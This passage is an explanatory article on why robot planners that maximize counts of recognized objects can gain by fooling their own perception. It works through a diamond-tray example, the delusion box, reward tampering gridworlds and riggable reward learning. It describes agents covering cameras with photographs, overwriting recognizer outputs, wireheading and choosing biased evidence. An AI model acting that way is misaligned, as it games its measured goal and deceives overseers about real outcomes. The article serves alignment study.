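# How planners that maximize counts of recognized objects can gain by fooling their own perception

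## What is a planner that counts recognized objects?

Many robots plan in two stages. A perception program first turns camera images and other sensor data into a short symbolic description of the objects in the scene, their types, and their arrangement. A planning program then uses that description to search for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome. A planner that counts recognized objects is an agent of this kind whose goal is to have as many objects of one type as possible, so it treats the outcome with the highest count as the best. The count can rise because there are more objects or because something has changed how the perception program arrives at its answer, and a planner that searches widely may find the second easier to bring about. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, regard this as one case of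 the broader problem of how to give an agent goals about the world when it receives only sensor data.

### The diamond maximizer

The usual example in that literature is a machine for making diamonds. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, poses the open problem of writing a program that, on an impossibly large but finite computer, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The problem allows this much computing power to set aside questions of efficiency, and even then nobody knows which program to write.

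Yudkowsky defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The agent's utility for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, measured along each atom's own path through spacetime. A diamond that lasts two thousand years therefore counts for twice as much as the same diamond lasting one thousand. An earlier version of the page had "three" instead of "four" until a reader asked about it. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours form graphite, so a machine built to the earlier definition would have made graphite instead of diamond.

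Yudkowsky chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition. Nobody can fully state a goal such as human welfare, and a powerful optimizer may find strange cases that fit the wording but not the intent. A precise goal should avoid most of that trouble, so if the task is still very hard, the difficulty must have another source. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in a comment that the diamond problem is much easier than the real one. Yudkowsky also proposed a simpler version, in which the computer is sealed off from the physics around it and the agent meets no other agents like itself. The main remaining difficulty is to identify the diamonds in the agent's own model of the world.

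### Goals about a webcam and goals about diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses why that should be difficult. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter published in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could predict the agent's next sensor readings from its actions. It gives more weight to simpler programs, drops those whose predictions fail, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The reward is one of the agent's inputs.

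Suppose AIXI has a webcam. Programmers know what each predicting program's output means, because it has to match the bits from the webcam, so they can write a goal about those bits. One of the programs may well contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, but the programmers have no general rule for finding out what format the model uses or where in memory the diamonds are represented. In an extreme case described on Arbital, a program predicts well because it simulates a whole universe in which an advanced civilization works out the predictions. A diamond counter for that program would have to find the civilization and read its thoughts.

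The programmers might settle for the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds. AIXI could then build a device that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. The same problem arises when a person teaches a goal by example. In Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, a teacher holds up strawberries in front of a webcam. The teacher wants the learner to identify the strawberry as the cause of the pixels, but the learner may instead identify the pixels themselves as the strawberry. A photograph would then satisfy the learned concept as well as real fruit does.

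Replacing AIXI's reward signal with a more general utility function does not remove the limit. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, made such a replacement, partly with alignment in mind, using a much wider class of utility functions, and proved that optimal policies still exist. These functions take a history of actions and percepts as input. In principle, such a function could return the expected number of diamonds given that history, but it would need its own model of how diamonds give rise to webcam images, which is what was missing in the first place.

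Some current robots have goals about camera input. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained networks of up to 8 billion parameters to predict how a robot's actions will change the features that a fixed image encoder extracts from its camera frames. The user supplies one image of the finished task, and the planner searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted features, after a set number of steps, have the smallest total absolute difference from that image's features. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) used the same rule. The rule doesn't refer to objects such as cups or blocks, so a photograph in front of the lens would score as well as the finished task if it produced the same features. Such a planner might never find this solution, however. RoboJEPA's real-robot tasks were grasping, lifting and moving objects, which give an arm little opportunity to put a photograph in front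 of the camera.

### What a fixed list of object types adds

One remedy is to require every world model to describe everything in terms of a schema, a fixed list of object types, properties and relations, rather than accept arbitrary programs as models. Arbital's thought experiment AIXI-atomic restricts the agent's hypotheses to simulated universes of classical atoms, all in one data format. Carbon is object type 6, and each atom's entry lists the atoms it is bonded to. A short program can then count the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms in any future the agent imagines, whichever hypothesis produced it.

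A second fixed function converts the simulated light that reaches the simulated webcam into predicted webcam data. This function is an observation model, the part of a world model that predicts what the sensors will show in each state of the world. AIXI-atomic uses its real webcam images only as evidence about which universe it is in, and its score comes from the atoms. A picture of diamond held in front of the lens therefore doesn't increase the count, provided the agent's hypotheses represent it as a picture.

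Arbital's design has a deliberate flaw. Real matter obeys quantum physics, which none of the agent's hypotheses can describe directly. After enough experiments, the simplest hypothesis that still fits would be that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to maximize diamond in the universe around that imaginary computer, and it is not obvious how it would behave. An agent that gives probability zero to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to what happens in them.

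Christiano objected in the comments that this difficulty is an artifact of the example. Writing a model of the world by hand and pointing to the diamonds in it seemed to him a dead end, even for diamonds. He argued that more serious proposals would learn from perception what a word such as "programmer" refers to, and that the same learning could preserve the meaning when the physics changes. He granted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem. His objection seems right about hand-written models of atoms. Planners in robotics partly follow the approach he preferred. People still write the list of object types, at the scale of jugs and blocks, but a trained network determines what is true of the objects in view.

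That change reverses the direction of the link between sensor data and the description of the world. AIXI-atomic starts with an imagined world, works out the images it would produce, and compares them with the real ones. A robot with a recognizer, the network or program that turns sensor data into values of the schema, starts with the image and produces the description directly. If the recognizer is wrong, the planner starts from a wrong description.

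### The parts, in one working system

*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024; presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025) describes a system for simulated robots that has all the parts of such a planner, and its code is short enough to follow. In one of its five test environments, a robot arm has to fill cups with coffee by putting a jug into a coffee machine, switching the machine on, taking the jug out and pouring.

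The *sensors* supply a colour image of the scene, along with numerical features such as object positions and how far the gripper is open.

The *recognizer* is a set of small Python functions called predicates, each of which answers a yes-or-no question about particular objects. For example, the predicate JugInMachine returns "false" if the robot is holding the jug. Otherwise, it crops the image to the jug and the machine and asks a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about pictures, whether the jug is inside the machine. To help the model, the system labels each object in the image with an ID number and also provides the previous image, the previous action and the previous answer to the question.

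Each predicate applied to particular objects gives one *schema variable*, which here is always true or false. The abstract state is the list of schema variables that are currently true, and the planner has no other information about the world. The object types are fixed from the start, but the system proposes candidate predicates during training and keeps the useful ones. In one run on the coffee task, it kept 9 of 46.

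The *world model* consists of rules for actions, which the system learns from its own attempts. Each rule has preconditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes. If the preconditions are all in the abstract state, then

new state = (old state ∪ added facts) \ deleted facts,

and otherwise the action is unavailable. The rule for switching on the machine requires JugInMachine and adds JugFilled. The rule for pouring requires JugFilled and a jug in the gripper, and adds CupFilled.

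The *search* chains these rules together from the current abstract state, using a standard algorithm such as A*, which tries the most promising partial plans first. The planner predicts the result of each action by applying its rule to get a new list of facts, without using the camera or querying the vision-language model.

The last part is the *score*. In the coffee task, the score tests whether every cup is filled at the end of the plan. A planner that maximizes a count would replace this test with a number, which is a small change. In another environment, where a machine starts only if two plates hold the same number of blocks, the system wrote a predicate that loops over the facts, counts the blocks on each plate and compares the totals. Counting the diamonds on a single tray takes about half that code.

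Other recent systems divide the work in a similar way. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), the planner evaluates all its predicates on the starting state and passes the result to an off-the-shelf symbolic planner. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model explores the scene and builds the starting state, and tree search then plans under explicit rules. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) uses a simulator as its world model, and only its state descriptions follow a schema. The paper notes that the schema must cover every object and relation that can occur, but that a bloated schema confuses the model. If the schema has no type for an object, such as a photograph of a diamond, the description must label it as something else or omit it.

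Recognizers of this kind make many mistakes even when no planner is exploiting them. The vision-language model in VisualPredicator could not reliably tell whether a jug was full, so Liang and colleagues supplied that predicate by hand. The model also could not distinguish wooden blocks from metal ones, or white from black, well enough to be useful, so the team used green and red instead. The system solved 65.3% of the coffee test tasks, compared with 99.3% for a version with hand-designed predicates and rules. Wrong answers about images are one likely cause of the gap, but flawed rules could also produce it.

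### A tray, a camera and three places to interfere

The running example is a robot that should maximize the number of diamonds on a tray. One camera points at the tray. A recognizer outputs a count of the diamonds on the tray from each camera image, and this count is a variable in the schema. The robot can fetch stones, but its arm can also reach the camera, and it may be able to change the computer that runs the recognizer.

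Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a similar case, in which an agent is supposed to put one apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a video camera, and a person presses a reward button on seeing an apricot. The camera image depends on many hidden variables, including the one the designers care about, which is whether an apricot is on the plate. While the agent can do little, it gets the reward when there is an apricot on the plate. Once it can do more, it can also affect other hidden variables, and some of these may be easier ways to get the reward. Arbital's examples include making cheap fake apricots, seizing the button, altering the connection between the button and the agent's input, and putting a television screen in front of a sensor.

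The robot could interfere with its perception of the tray in three places. It could change the scene in front of the camera by sliding a photograph of ten diamonds under the lens or standing a mirror beside the tray. It could tamper with the sensor by replacing the camera or feeding an old recording into its cable. It could also alter the recognizer's software by changing a weight or overwriting the output, which wouldn't require a convincing image.

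Perception tampering means changing how the sensor data or the recognizer's outputs depend on the objects, so that the reported number of diamonds rises but the actual number does not. A misreading is an error the recognizer makes while both it and the sensor are intact. If the robot puts cut glass on the tray and the recognizer reports a diamond, that is a misreading, even if the robot chose the glass to fool it. The two can look alike when both happen in front of the lens. One way to tell them apart is to imagine taking one real diamond off the tray. With the glass there, the report still falls by one, as before. With the photograph over the lens it stays at ten, and with the mirror it may fall by two, so in both cases the robot has changed how the report depends on the diamonds. The distinction may not affect the robot's score, but it matters to the engineers, because a better recognizer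 can fix the error with the glass, but even a perfectly accurate one does not protect against an overwritten output.

### Four counts

Suppose the tray is empty and the robot has slid the photograph of ten diamonds under the lens. "The number of diamonds" can mean four things.

- The **true count** is how many diamonds really are on the tray. It is 0.
- The **recognized count** is how many the recognizer reports from the sensor data. It is 10.
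- The **believed count** is the expected number of diamonds given everything the agent has seen and done so far; in symbols, E[N | h], where N is the true count and h the history of observations and actions. An agent that has a record of moving the photograph, and a model of what photographs do to cameras, should arrive at a number near 0. An agent that copies the recognizer's report into its description of the world has a believed count of 10.
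- The **predicted count** is the number that the world model, as it stands when planning, expects a plan to produce. It belongs to a plan. Before the robot moved, there was one predicted count for sliding the photograph under the lens and another for fetching a diamond from the drawer.

No program can access the true count, so every design must score one of the other three. The code doesn't always make clear which one, because a variable named "diamonds on tray" may hold any of them. In VisualPredicator, the believed and recognized values are nearly the same. Its variables are true or false with no probability attached, and Liang and colleagues mention degrees of belief, such as 0.9 for a filled jug, only as a possible improvement. The only history it uses is the previous action, image and answer, which accompany each question to the network. A tray robot built the same way would take the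 count of 10 from the photograph as its starting state. Its rules would then predict a count of 11 after it fetched one more diamond, when the tray would actually hold one.

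## When does fooling its perception raise the planner's score?

Whether the planner raises its score by fooling its perception depends on which count it maximizes. Suppose the tray is empty and the robot can either fetch two diamonds from the drawer or slide the photograph of ten diamonds under the lens. Both plans are certain to work, and the recognizer makes no mistakes when it has a clear view.

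Let h be the history of everything the robot has seen and done so far, and let π be a plan. When the plan ends, the tray will hold N diamonds, the camera will supply an image o, and the robot will have a longer history h′. The recognizer is a function f from images to numbers. The three counts that a program can use as a score then become:

- **Expected recognized count:** E[f(o) | h, π], averaged over the images that might arrive.
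- **Expected future believed count:** E[E[N | h′] | h, π], averaged over the histories the robot might have by the end of the plan.
- **Predicted count:** E[N | h, π].

The table needs two columns for the believed count, one for a robot that copies the recognizer's report and one for a robot that also uses its record of its past actions.

| Plan | True count | Recognized | Believed (copied from recognizer) | Believed (using record of actions) | Predicted |
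|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch two diamonds | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slide in the photograph | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch two, then slide in the photograph | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

A planner that maximizes the recognized count chooses the photograph, which scores 10, over fetching, which scores 2. So does a planner whose beliefs just copy the recognizer. Under the other two scores, fetching gets 2 and the photograph gets 0, and the last row ties with the first. A planner that maximizes the predicted count has no reason to use the photograph, but its only reasons to avoid it are the effort and the lost view of the tray.

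### Why exact beliefs leave nothing to gain

The last two columns agree for a general reason. By the law of total expectation, if you take the average of a quantity under each of several conditions, and then average those results according to how likely each condition is, you get the quantity's overall average. Applied to the tray:

Σ P(h′ | h, π) · E[N | h′]
= Σ Σ n · P(N = n | h′) · P(h′ | h, π)
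= Σ n · P(N = n | h, π)
= E[N | h, π].

The sums run over the possible future histories h′ and counts n. The first line is the expected future believed count, and the last is the predicted count. For each count, the step from the second line to the third adds up the probabilities of getting that count together with each history. This step relies on the plan affecting the tray only through the robot's actions. Since h′ lists those actions, knowing the plan as well gives no more information about the count.

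Suppose the drawer contains a closed bag, with a 70% chance that it holds two diamonds and a 30% chance that it holds none. The predicted count for fetching and opening the bag is 1.4. Afterwards the robot will believe there are either two diamonds or none, and the probability-weighted average of those counts is also 1.4. The robot can therefore expect to learn something by looking, but it can't expect its estimate to rise or fall on average.

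Robotics has long relied on this result. Kaelbling et al. (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, gave the standard account of planning with incomplete information. Their agent keeps a probability b(s) for each state s the world might be in. After an action a and an observation o, it calculates

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / P(o | a, b),

where T is the probability that the action leads from s to s′ and O is the probability of then getting that observation. The action appears in both. In one of their examples, a robot moves along a corridor of four squares and can recognize only the third, which is the goal. Each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. The robot starts out equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. If it tries to go east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for those squares become 10%, 45% and 45%. The same formula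 gives 90%, 5% and 5% if it tries to go west and sees exactly the same thing.

Kaelbling et al. scored plans by the reward the agent expects given its beliefs. They conceded that such an agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answered that the score equals the expected real reward if the models of movement and sensing are correct, because the beliefs then match the true probabilities.

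The word "correct" matters because the equality compares two numbers from the same model, so it holds even when that model is wrong. If the robot's world model treated a photograph of ten diamonds as ten real diamonds, the predicted count and the expected believed count would both be 10.

Philosophers have reached the same result by studying self-deception. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow considers people who want to believe they are popular, whether or not they are, and argues that they cannot plan an inquiry that they expect to favour that belief. Similarly, someone who chooses a creationist book over a biology textbook, expecting its facts to be one-sided, cannot expect it to weaken their belief in evolution, because they have already allowed for the bias. The book will weaken that belief only if its facts are more impressive than the reader expected, and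 nobody can expect that in advance.

Salow sets aside three ways of influencing one's own beliefs that do work. You can exploit a known flaw in your reasoning, do something that is evidence for the belief, or arrange to forget something. For example, you could ask a friend to tell you in a year that you are popular, knowing that you will have forgotten the request. A robot's engineers could build in any of these by accident. Forgetting may be the easiest, since a program that stores only its latest action, like VisualPredicator, soon has no record that it moved a photograph. Its believed count would then rise to 10, and a planner that predicted this could plan to bring it about.

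### An estimator that assumes a clear lens

The equality can fail even if the robot doesn't copy the recognizer blindly. Suppose its estimator, the program that updates its beliefs, is Bayesian and tracks every stone the robot moves, but always assumes that nothing is covering the lens. There is a 1% chance that someone has left ten diamonds on the tray, and otherwise it is empty. With a clear lens, the recognizer reports ten diamonds 95% of the time when ten are there and 0.1% of the time when the tray is empty.

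The robot slides in the photograph and the recognizer reports ten. The estimator calculates the probability that there really are ten diamonds as

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.906,

so the believed count is about 9.06. An estimator that took the photograph into account would reason that the report was going to be ten whatever was on the tray. It would leave the probability at 1% and the believed count at 0.1, which is also the predicted count. Fetching two diamonds gives 2.1 on either score. A planner that maximizes its expected future believed count, and whose world model correctly predicts what the photograph will do to the camera, therefore prefers the photograph by 9.06 to 2.1.

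The law of total expectation fails here because one model predicts which reports will arrive and another turns those reports into beliefs. If both assumed a clear lens, the predicted chance of a report of ten after sliding in the photograph would be only about 1%. The expected believed count would be 0.1 again, so the planner would gain nothing by using the photograph. The incentive appears when the planner's model of the camera is better than the estimator's. An engineer can therefore create this incentive by improving the world model without changing the estimator.

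Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a closely related result in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Wireheading is an agent's interference with its own reward signal. Their agent is unsure which utility function u it should maximize and treats its reward r as evidence about u. The probability distribution B predicts the reward signal that the agent will actually receive in each state of the world. A second distribution, C, predicts the reward it would receive if the signal were accurate, and the agent uses C to update its beliefs about u. In a state where the agent has rigged its sensor to report the maximum reward, B gives that reward a probability near 1, while C may give it a much lower one.

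Everitt and Hutter showed that this agent assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximizer does. After a reward of r in state s, the only utility functions still possible are those with u(s) = r, so the expected utility is r. Learning from a signal on the assumption that it is honest therefore gives no protection against self-deception. They also proved that if the agent may only take actions for which B and C agree, the reward drops out of the formula, and only the state of the world and the agent's existing beliefs about u affect its choice. The proof uses the same cancellation as the tray calculation. They give the example of checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change how likely you think it is that there is milk, though seeing milk should. The self-deluding agent looks into the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of its eyes.

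Selective recording breaks the equality in another way. Suppose stone 7 has a 50% chance of being a diamond. If the recognizer confirms it's a diamond, the robot records that as a fact; otherwise it records nothing and its belief stays at 50%. The expected belief after looking is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so looking at stones raises the score without changing the stones. An exact Bayesian would also treat the missing confirmation as evidence.

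Epistemologists worry about a similar problem. On an externalist view of evidence, a person looking at a real diamond may have "there is a diamond" as evidence, while a person looking at a perfect fake has only "there seems to be a diamond" and cannot tell the difference. Salow argues against this view on the grounds that it would make biased inquiry possible. *Updating for Externalists* agrees that externalists who update in the standard way could design experiments guaranteed to raise their confidence in a claim, but it proposes a new updating rule rather than rejecting externalism. The fix is simpler for the robot, whose log should include both "the recognizer reported a diamond" and "the recognizer reported no diamond" as possible entries, but never "there is a diamond".

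### Counting only what passes a threshold

A planner with exact beliefs still has an incentive to fool its perception if the score rounds those beliefs. Many schemas require rounding, because a variable such as "stone 7 is a diamond" can only be true or false. Suppose a stone counts as a diamond once the robot's belief that it is one reaches 0.9. The tray holds thirty stones, each with a 0.6 chance of being a diamond.

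If the robot does not examine the stones, none of them counts. If it examines them with a perfect test, it finds about 18 diamonds, and only those count, which is 0.6 per stone. Now suppose it uses a worse test, perhaps by looking from further away, which passes every diamond but also one glass stone in six. The 18 diamonds pass, along with 2 of the 12 glass stones. The robot then assigns each stone that passed a probability of 18/20 = 0.9 of being a diamond, which is just enough for the stone to count, so 20 stones count, or 0.667 per stone. The robot has no false beliefs and knows how bad its test is, but it scores higher by choosing the less accurate test.

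Adding up the beliefs themselves gives 18 in all three cases, as the equality requires. The equality also limits how much the robot can gain. The average belief must stay at 0.6 and every counted stone needs a belief of at least 0.9, so at most two thirds of the stones (0.6/0.9) can be counted. The same limit applies to a trick Salow mentions, which is to gather evidence only until one's belief first passes 0.9.

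Economists call this persuasion. The main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is a prosecutor who chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result truthfully to a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60%, despite knowing why the prosecutor chose it. Under Bayes's rule, the judge's estimates of the probability of guilt must average 30%, but the choice of investigation affects how they are spread around that average. The prosecutor gets as many as possible to land exactly on the 50% threshold for conviction. In the robot, the planner corresponds to the prosecutor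 and the scoring rule to the judge.

For smoother scores, according to Kamenica and Gentzkow, full information is best if the score curves upward as a function of belief (is convex), and no information is best if it curves downward (is concave). A robot with a concave score would gain by not looking at the tray at all. Only a score that is linear in the belief gives the robot nothing to gain from choosing what to see, apart from the usual benefit of making better decisions later.

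### When the agent treats its own action as evidence

*Conditioning* on an action means learning that it happened and drawing conclusions about what led to it. This is the right way to treat other people's actions, but it misleads an agent that applies it to its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. A model learns from recordings of an expert who always knows where the prize is and opens that box. The recordings do not show how the expert knows.

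As a prediction of the expert, the model is perfect. If the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1. Now an agent uses the same model to choose for itself. Not knowing where the prize is, it picks box 1 at random and adds this choice to its history. The model then gives

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = 1,

and the agent is certain of a prize before opening the box. It would have been just as certain had it picked box 2. The correct probability is 1/2, because a random choice has no connection with where the prize is. To get this answer, the agent has to treat its choice as an intervention, written do(a). An intervention cuts the link between the action and whatever would normally have caused it, and leaves only the action's effects. Ortega and colleagues point out that calculating an intervention requires knowing what causes what, which the recordings alone may not reveal.

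Suppose engineers train the tray robot on recordings of a jeweller who polishes the tray only when there are diamonds on it, and the recordings do not show what is on the tray. A robot that conditions on its own polishing will predict diamonds whenever it polishes. It can then raise its predicted count by polishing, without touching the camera or adding a diamond. The predicted and believed counts are still equal, since both come from the same mistaken conditioning, but the predicted count no longer describes what the action causes.

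Standard methods in control and reinforcement learning avoid this error because they treat actions as inputs to the model rather than as events it must explain. The danger is greatest when a single network learns to predict both actions and observations from someone else's behaviour. Ortega and colleagues warn that the error also affects planners that condition on success, which choose whatever the expert was likely to do in recordings that ended well. An agent that conditions on "the tray ends up full" assumes hidden facts that make a full tray likely.

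*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) measures the size of the delusion by comparing how the expert acts when the hidden state is known with how the model acts without it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For the two boxes, it is one bit, the information needed to identify the box that holds the prize. Retraining the model on the behaviour of an agent that lacks the hidden information removes the delusion, and this can take little further training once the model has learned most of the task from recordings.

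### The delusion box

All these failures involve a score based on beliefs. If the score is computed directly from the sensor data, accurate beliefs don't help, because an agent can know that an image is fake and still raise its score with it. Ring and Orseau made this argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using agents closely modelled on AIXI, which have exact Bayesian beliefs and unlimited computing power.

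Ring and Orseau add a device called the delusion box to the agent's surroundings. Every observation passes through the box before it reaches the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a short program that the box runs on the next observation. At first the box leaves observations unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to assign some probability p to the box's existence.

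Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let r be the average reward the agent expects if it does not use the box. If it does use the box, and the box exists, it can set its reward to 1 at every step, so this option is worth at least p. Not using the box is worth at most

p · r + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − p(1 − r).

Using it is therefore better once p > 1 − p(1 − r), which rearranges to

p > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects no reward from honest work will use the box by the time it assigns a probability above 0.5 to the box existing. This threshold is about 0.67 if the agent expects a reward of r = 0.5 from honest work, and about 0.91 if r = 0.9. Only an agent that already expects the maximum reward will never pass the threshold.

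These thresholds are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that honest work would earn a perfect reward in every world without a box. In the tray example, suppose a report of ten diamonds is worth 1, so fetching two is worth 0.2. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.56. But if fetching is worth 0.2 whether or not the photograph trick works, and a failed trick is worth nothing, the robot should try the trick whenever its chance of working exceeds 0.2.

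Ring and Orseau also consider an agent scored on whether its observations match a goal, with the score halving for each step of delay. This resembles a planner that stops when the recognizer reports a target number. The agent uses the box if p exceeds 2^(k − m), where k is the length of the shortest sequence of fake observations that meets the goal and m is the number of steps needed to meet it without the box. If faking takes three steps and meeting the goal without the box takes ten, any probability above 1/128 is enough. An agent scored on predicting its observations correctly uses the box to make them predictable. Of the four kinds of agent they discuss, only the one scored on learning as much as possible about its surroundings avoids constant use of the box, because the box would block that information.

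Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. Hibbard (2012), who proposed computing utility from a learned model of the environment instead, agreed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that they fall short of complete proofs. The inequality is only algebra, but it is less certain that exploration will make the agent confident enough that the box exists. A real robot might never discover such a device.

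### Fake diamonds on the camera

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid similar to the tray example. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around the grid and is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only four squares above and to the right of itself, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. The grid contains one real diamond and a special square that adds a fake diamond to the agent's view on each visit. The fakes stay in the same place in the agent's view as it moves. If it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

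Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering, meaning interference with the information that the reward function receives. They distinguish it from rewriting the reward function itself. They trace the incentive with a causal influence diagram, which draws the agent's decisions, its rewards and everything relevant in between as points, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. In the grid there is such a path:

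first action → state of the lens → next observation → next reward.

A diagram like this can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing *may* affect another. For the tray, the path that matters for the predicted count runs from the robot's actions to the diamonds to the score, without passing through the lens. If the planner instead maximizes its future believed count, a path does run through the lens, because the photograph changes the image and the image affects the belief. The equality shows that with exact updating, the planner still gains nothing on average from this path. The planner gains a lot if the estimator wrongly assumes that the lens is clear.

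Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from other errors much as the tray example did, so a photograph over the lens counts as tampering but a tray of cut glass does not. They add that the way observations depend on the objects normally changes somewhat, for example when an agent turns its head.

The incentive is weaker when the planner and the reward function share the same observations, because an agent that covers its lens with fake diamonds can no longer see where the real ones are. The diagram shows this as a second path, from the observation to the agent's next action and then to a later reward. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fool that camera and keep its own view clear, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger. This would be the case for a tray robot with an extra camera on its wrist.

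If the robot uses the same camera for scoring and for acting, fooling the camera also blinds the robot, but this protects the score only to the extent that the robot still needs to see. A photograph of ten diamonds scores higher than the two real ones in the drawer, so the robot loses little if the photograph blocks the view it needs to fetch them. A shared camera also fails to protect the score if the agent can alter only the data that determines it. In Ring and Orseau's argument, the reward-maximizing agent replaces only the reward signal and still receives everything else, while the agents that pursue observations or correct predictions have to blind themselves. Recognizers often look only at a small crop of the image, as VisualPredicator's does, and a robot could fake that crop while using the rest of the image to find its way around.

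### Choosing which camera to believe

No action can change whether stone 7 was a diamond all along. If the robot's beliefs are exact, its expected future belief about stone 7 is therefore the same under every plan, including plans that interfere with the camera. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) turned this property into a requirement for agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. They call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's behavior does not affect the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over what it might learn. The agent's expected reward function is then a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value.

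In their example, a child asks one parent for career advice and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if the child should be a banker, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 if the child should be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child determines the answer by choosing whom to ask. Even if the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right, the child still asks her, since 10 − 1 is more than 1.

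A tray robot with two cameras would have the same problem if its schema variable for stone 7 took its value from whichever camera the robot used first. If the world model predicts that the left camera will report a diamond and the right one glass, the robot can make stone 7 count as a diamond by using the left camera first. It doesn't have to alter either camera or put anything in front of them.

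Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a grid version of the child's problem, with a small penalty for each step, and took the mother's answer as the correct one. When the mother was going to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the best policy was to go straight to the money, for a reward of 9.9. The riggable agent first walked to the mother to hear her answer, although it was already certain, and got 9.5. When both parents were going to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking. Without an answer, its reward function was an even mixture of those for the two careers, so it went straight to the money and scored 4.9 by its own calculation. It scored −0.1 by the correct reward function, when it could have scored 0.9. An exact Bayesian agent would have taken the predictable answer into account without having to hear it.

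An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. They therefore define a stronger condition, *uninfluenceable*, under which the environment alone determines the correct reward function and the agent can only find out what it is. Exact beliefs about whether stone 7 is a diamond meet the corresponding condition for facts. A recognizer's report does not, because it also depends on where the robot points the camera and what the robot puts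 in front of the lens.

The stronger condition is hard to meet if people can also correct the learning process. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process that people can modify while it is running will be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance. They would have to define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking in the child's case, and what counts as a diamond in the tray example.

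## Does scoring predicted states remove the incentive?

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that receives no reward at all. As Hibbard recounts, Dewey had argued that an agent working for reward will change its surroundings to get the reward, whether or not this achieves what its designers intended. Dewey's *observation-utility* agent has a built-in utility function U instead. It applies U to every history h′ of actions and observations that a plan π might lead to, and chooses the plan with the highest value of

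Σ P(h′ | h, π) · U(h′).

An agent that scores predicted states gains nothing by forging its reward signal. But if its utility function U runs the recognizer on the last camera image, showing the camera a photograph of ten diamonds still scores 10.

U can work better if it also depends on the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed rule for acting reliably does the task, a utility function that rewards the agent only while it follows that rule gives it nothing to gain by tampering. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, the function would reward the agent only if it takes one step up, then steps to the right, then stops. As they admit, anyone who could write this function could more easily program the moves directly. *Save the princess*, a post on the forum LessWrong about giving AIXI a utility function, has a similar weakness. It proves that an agent with a "well-specified"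 utility function won't build a delusion box like Ring and Orseau's. But the proof holds only if the designers have already identified every environment in which such a box is possible and set the utilities there accordingly.

### Computing utility from a learned model

Hibbard's proposal replaces this foresight with a general procedure. The agent first learns a model of its environment, then computes utility from the state of the model. Hibbard explains the idea with his dogs. He cannot see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness, and he judges it from his mental picture of the house rather than from what he can see. Watching a film changes his picture of a make-believe world but not his picture of the kitchen.

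In the first step, the agent looks for the program q that best explains its history h:

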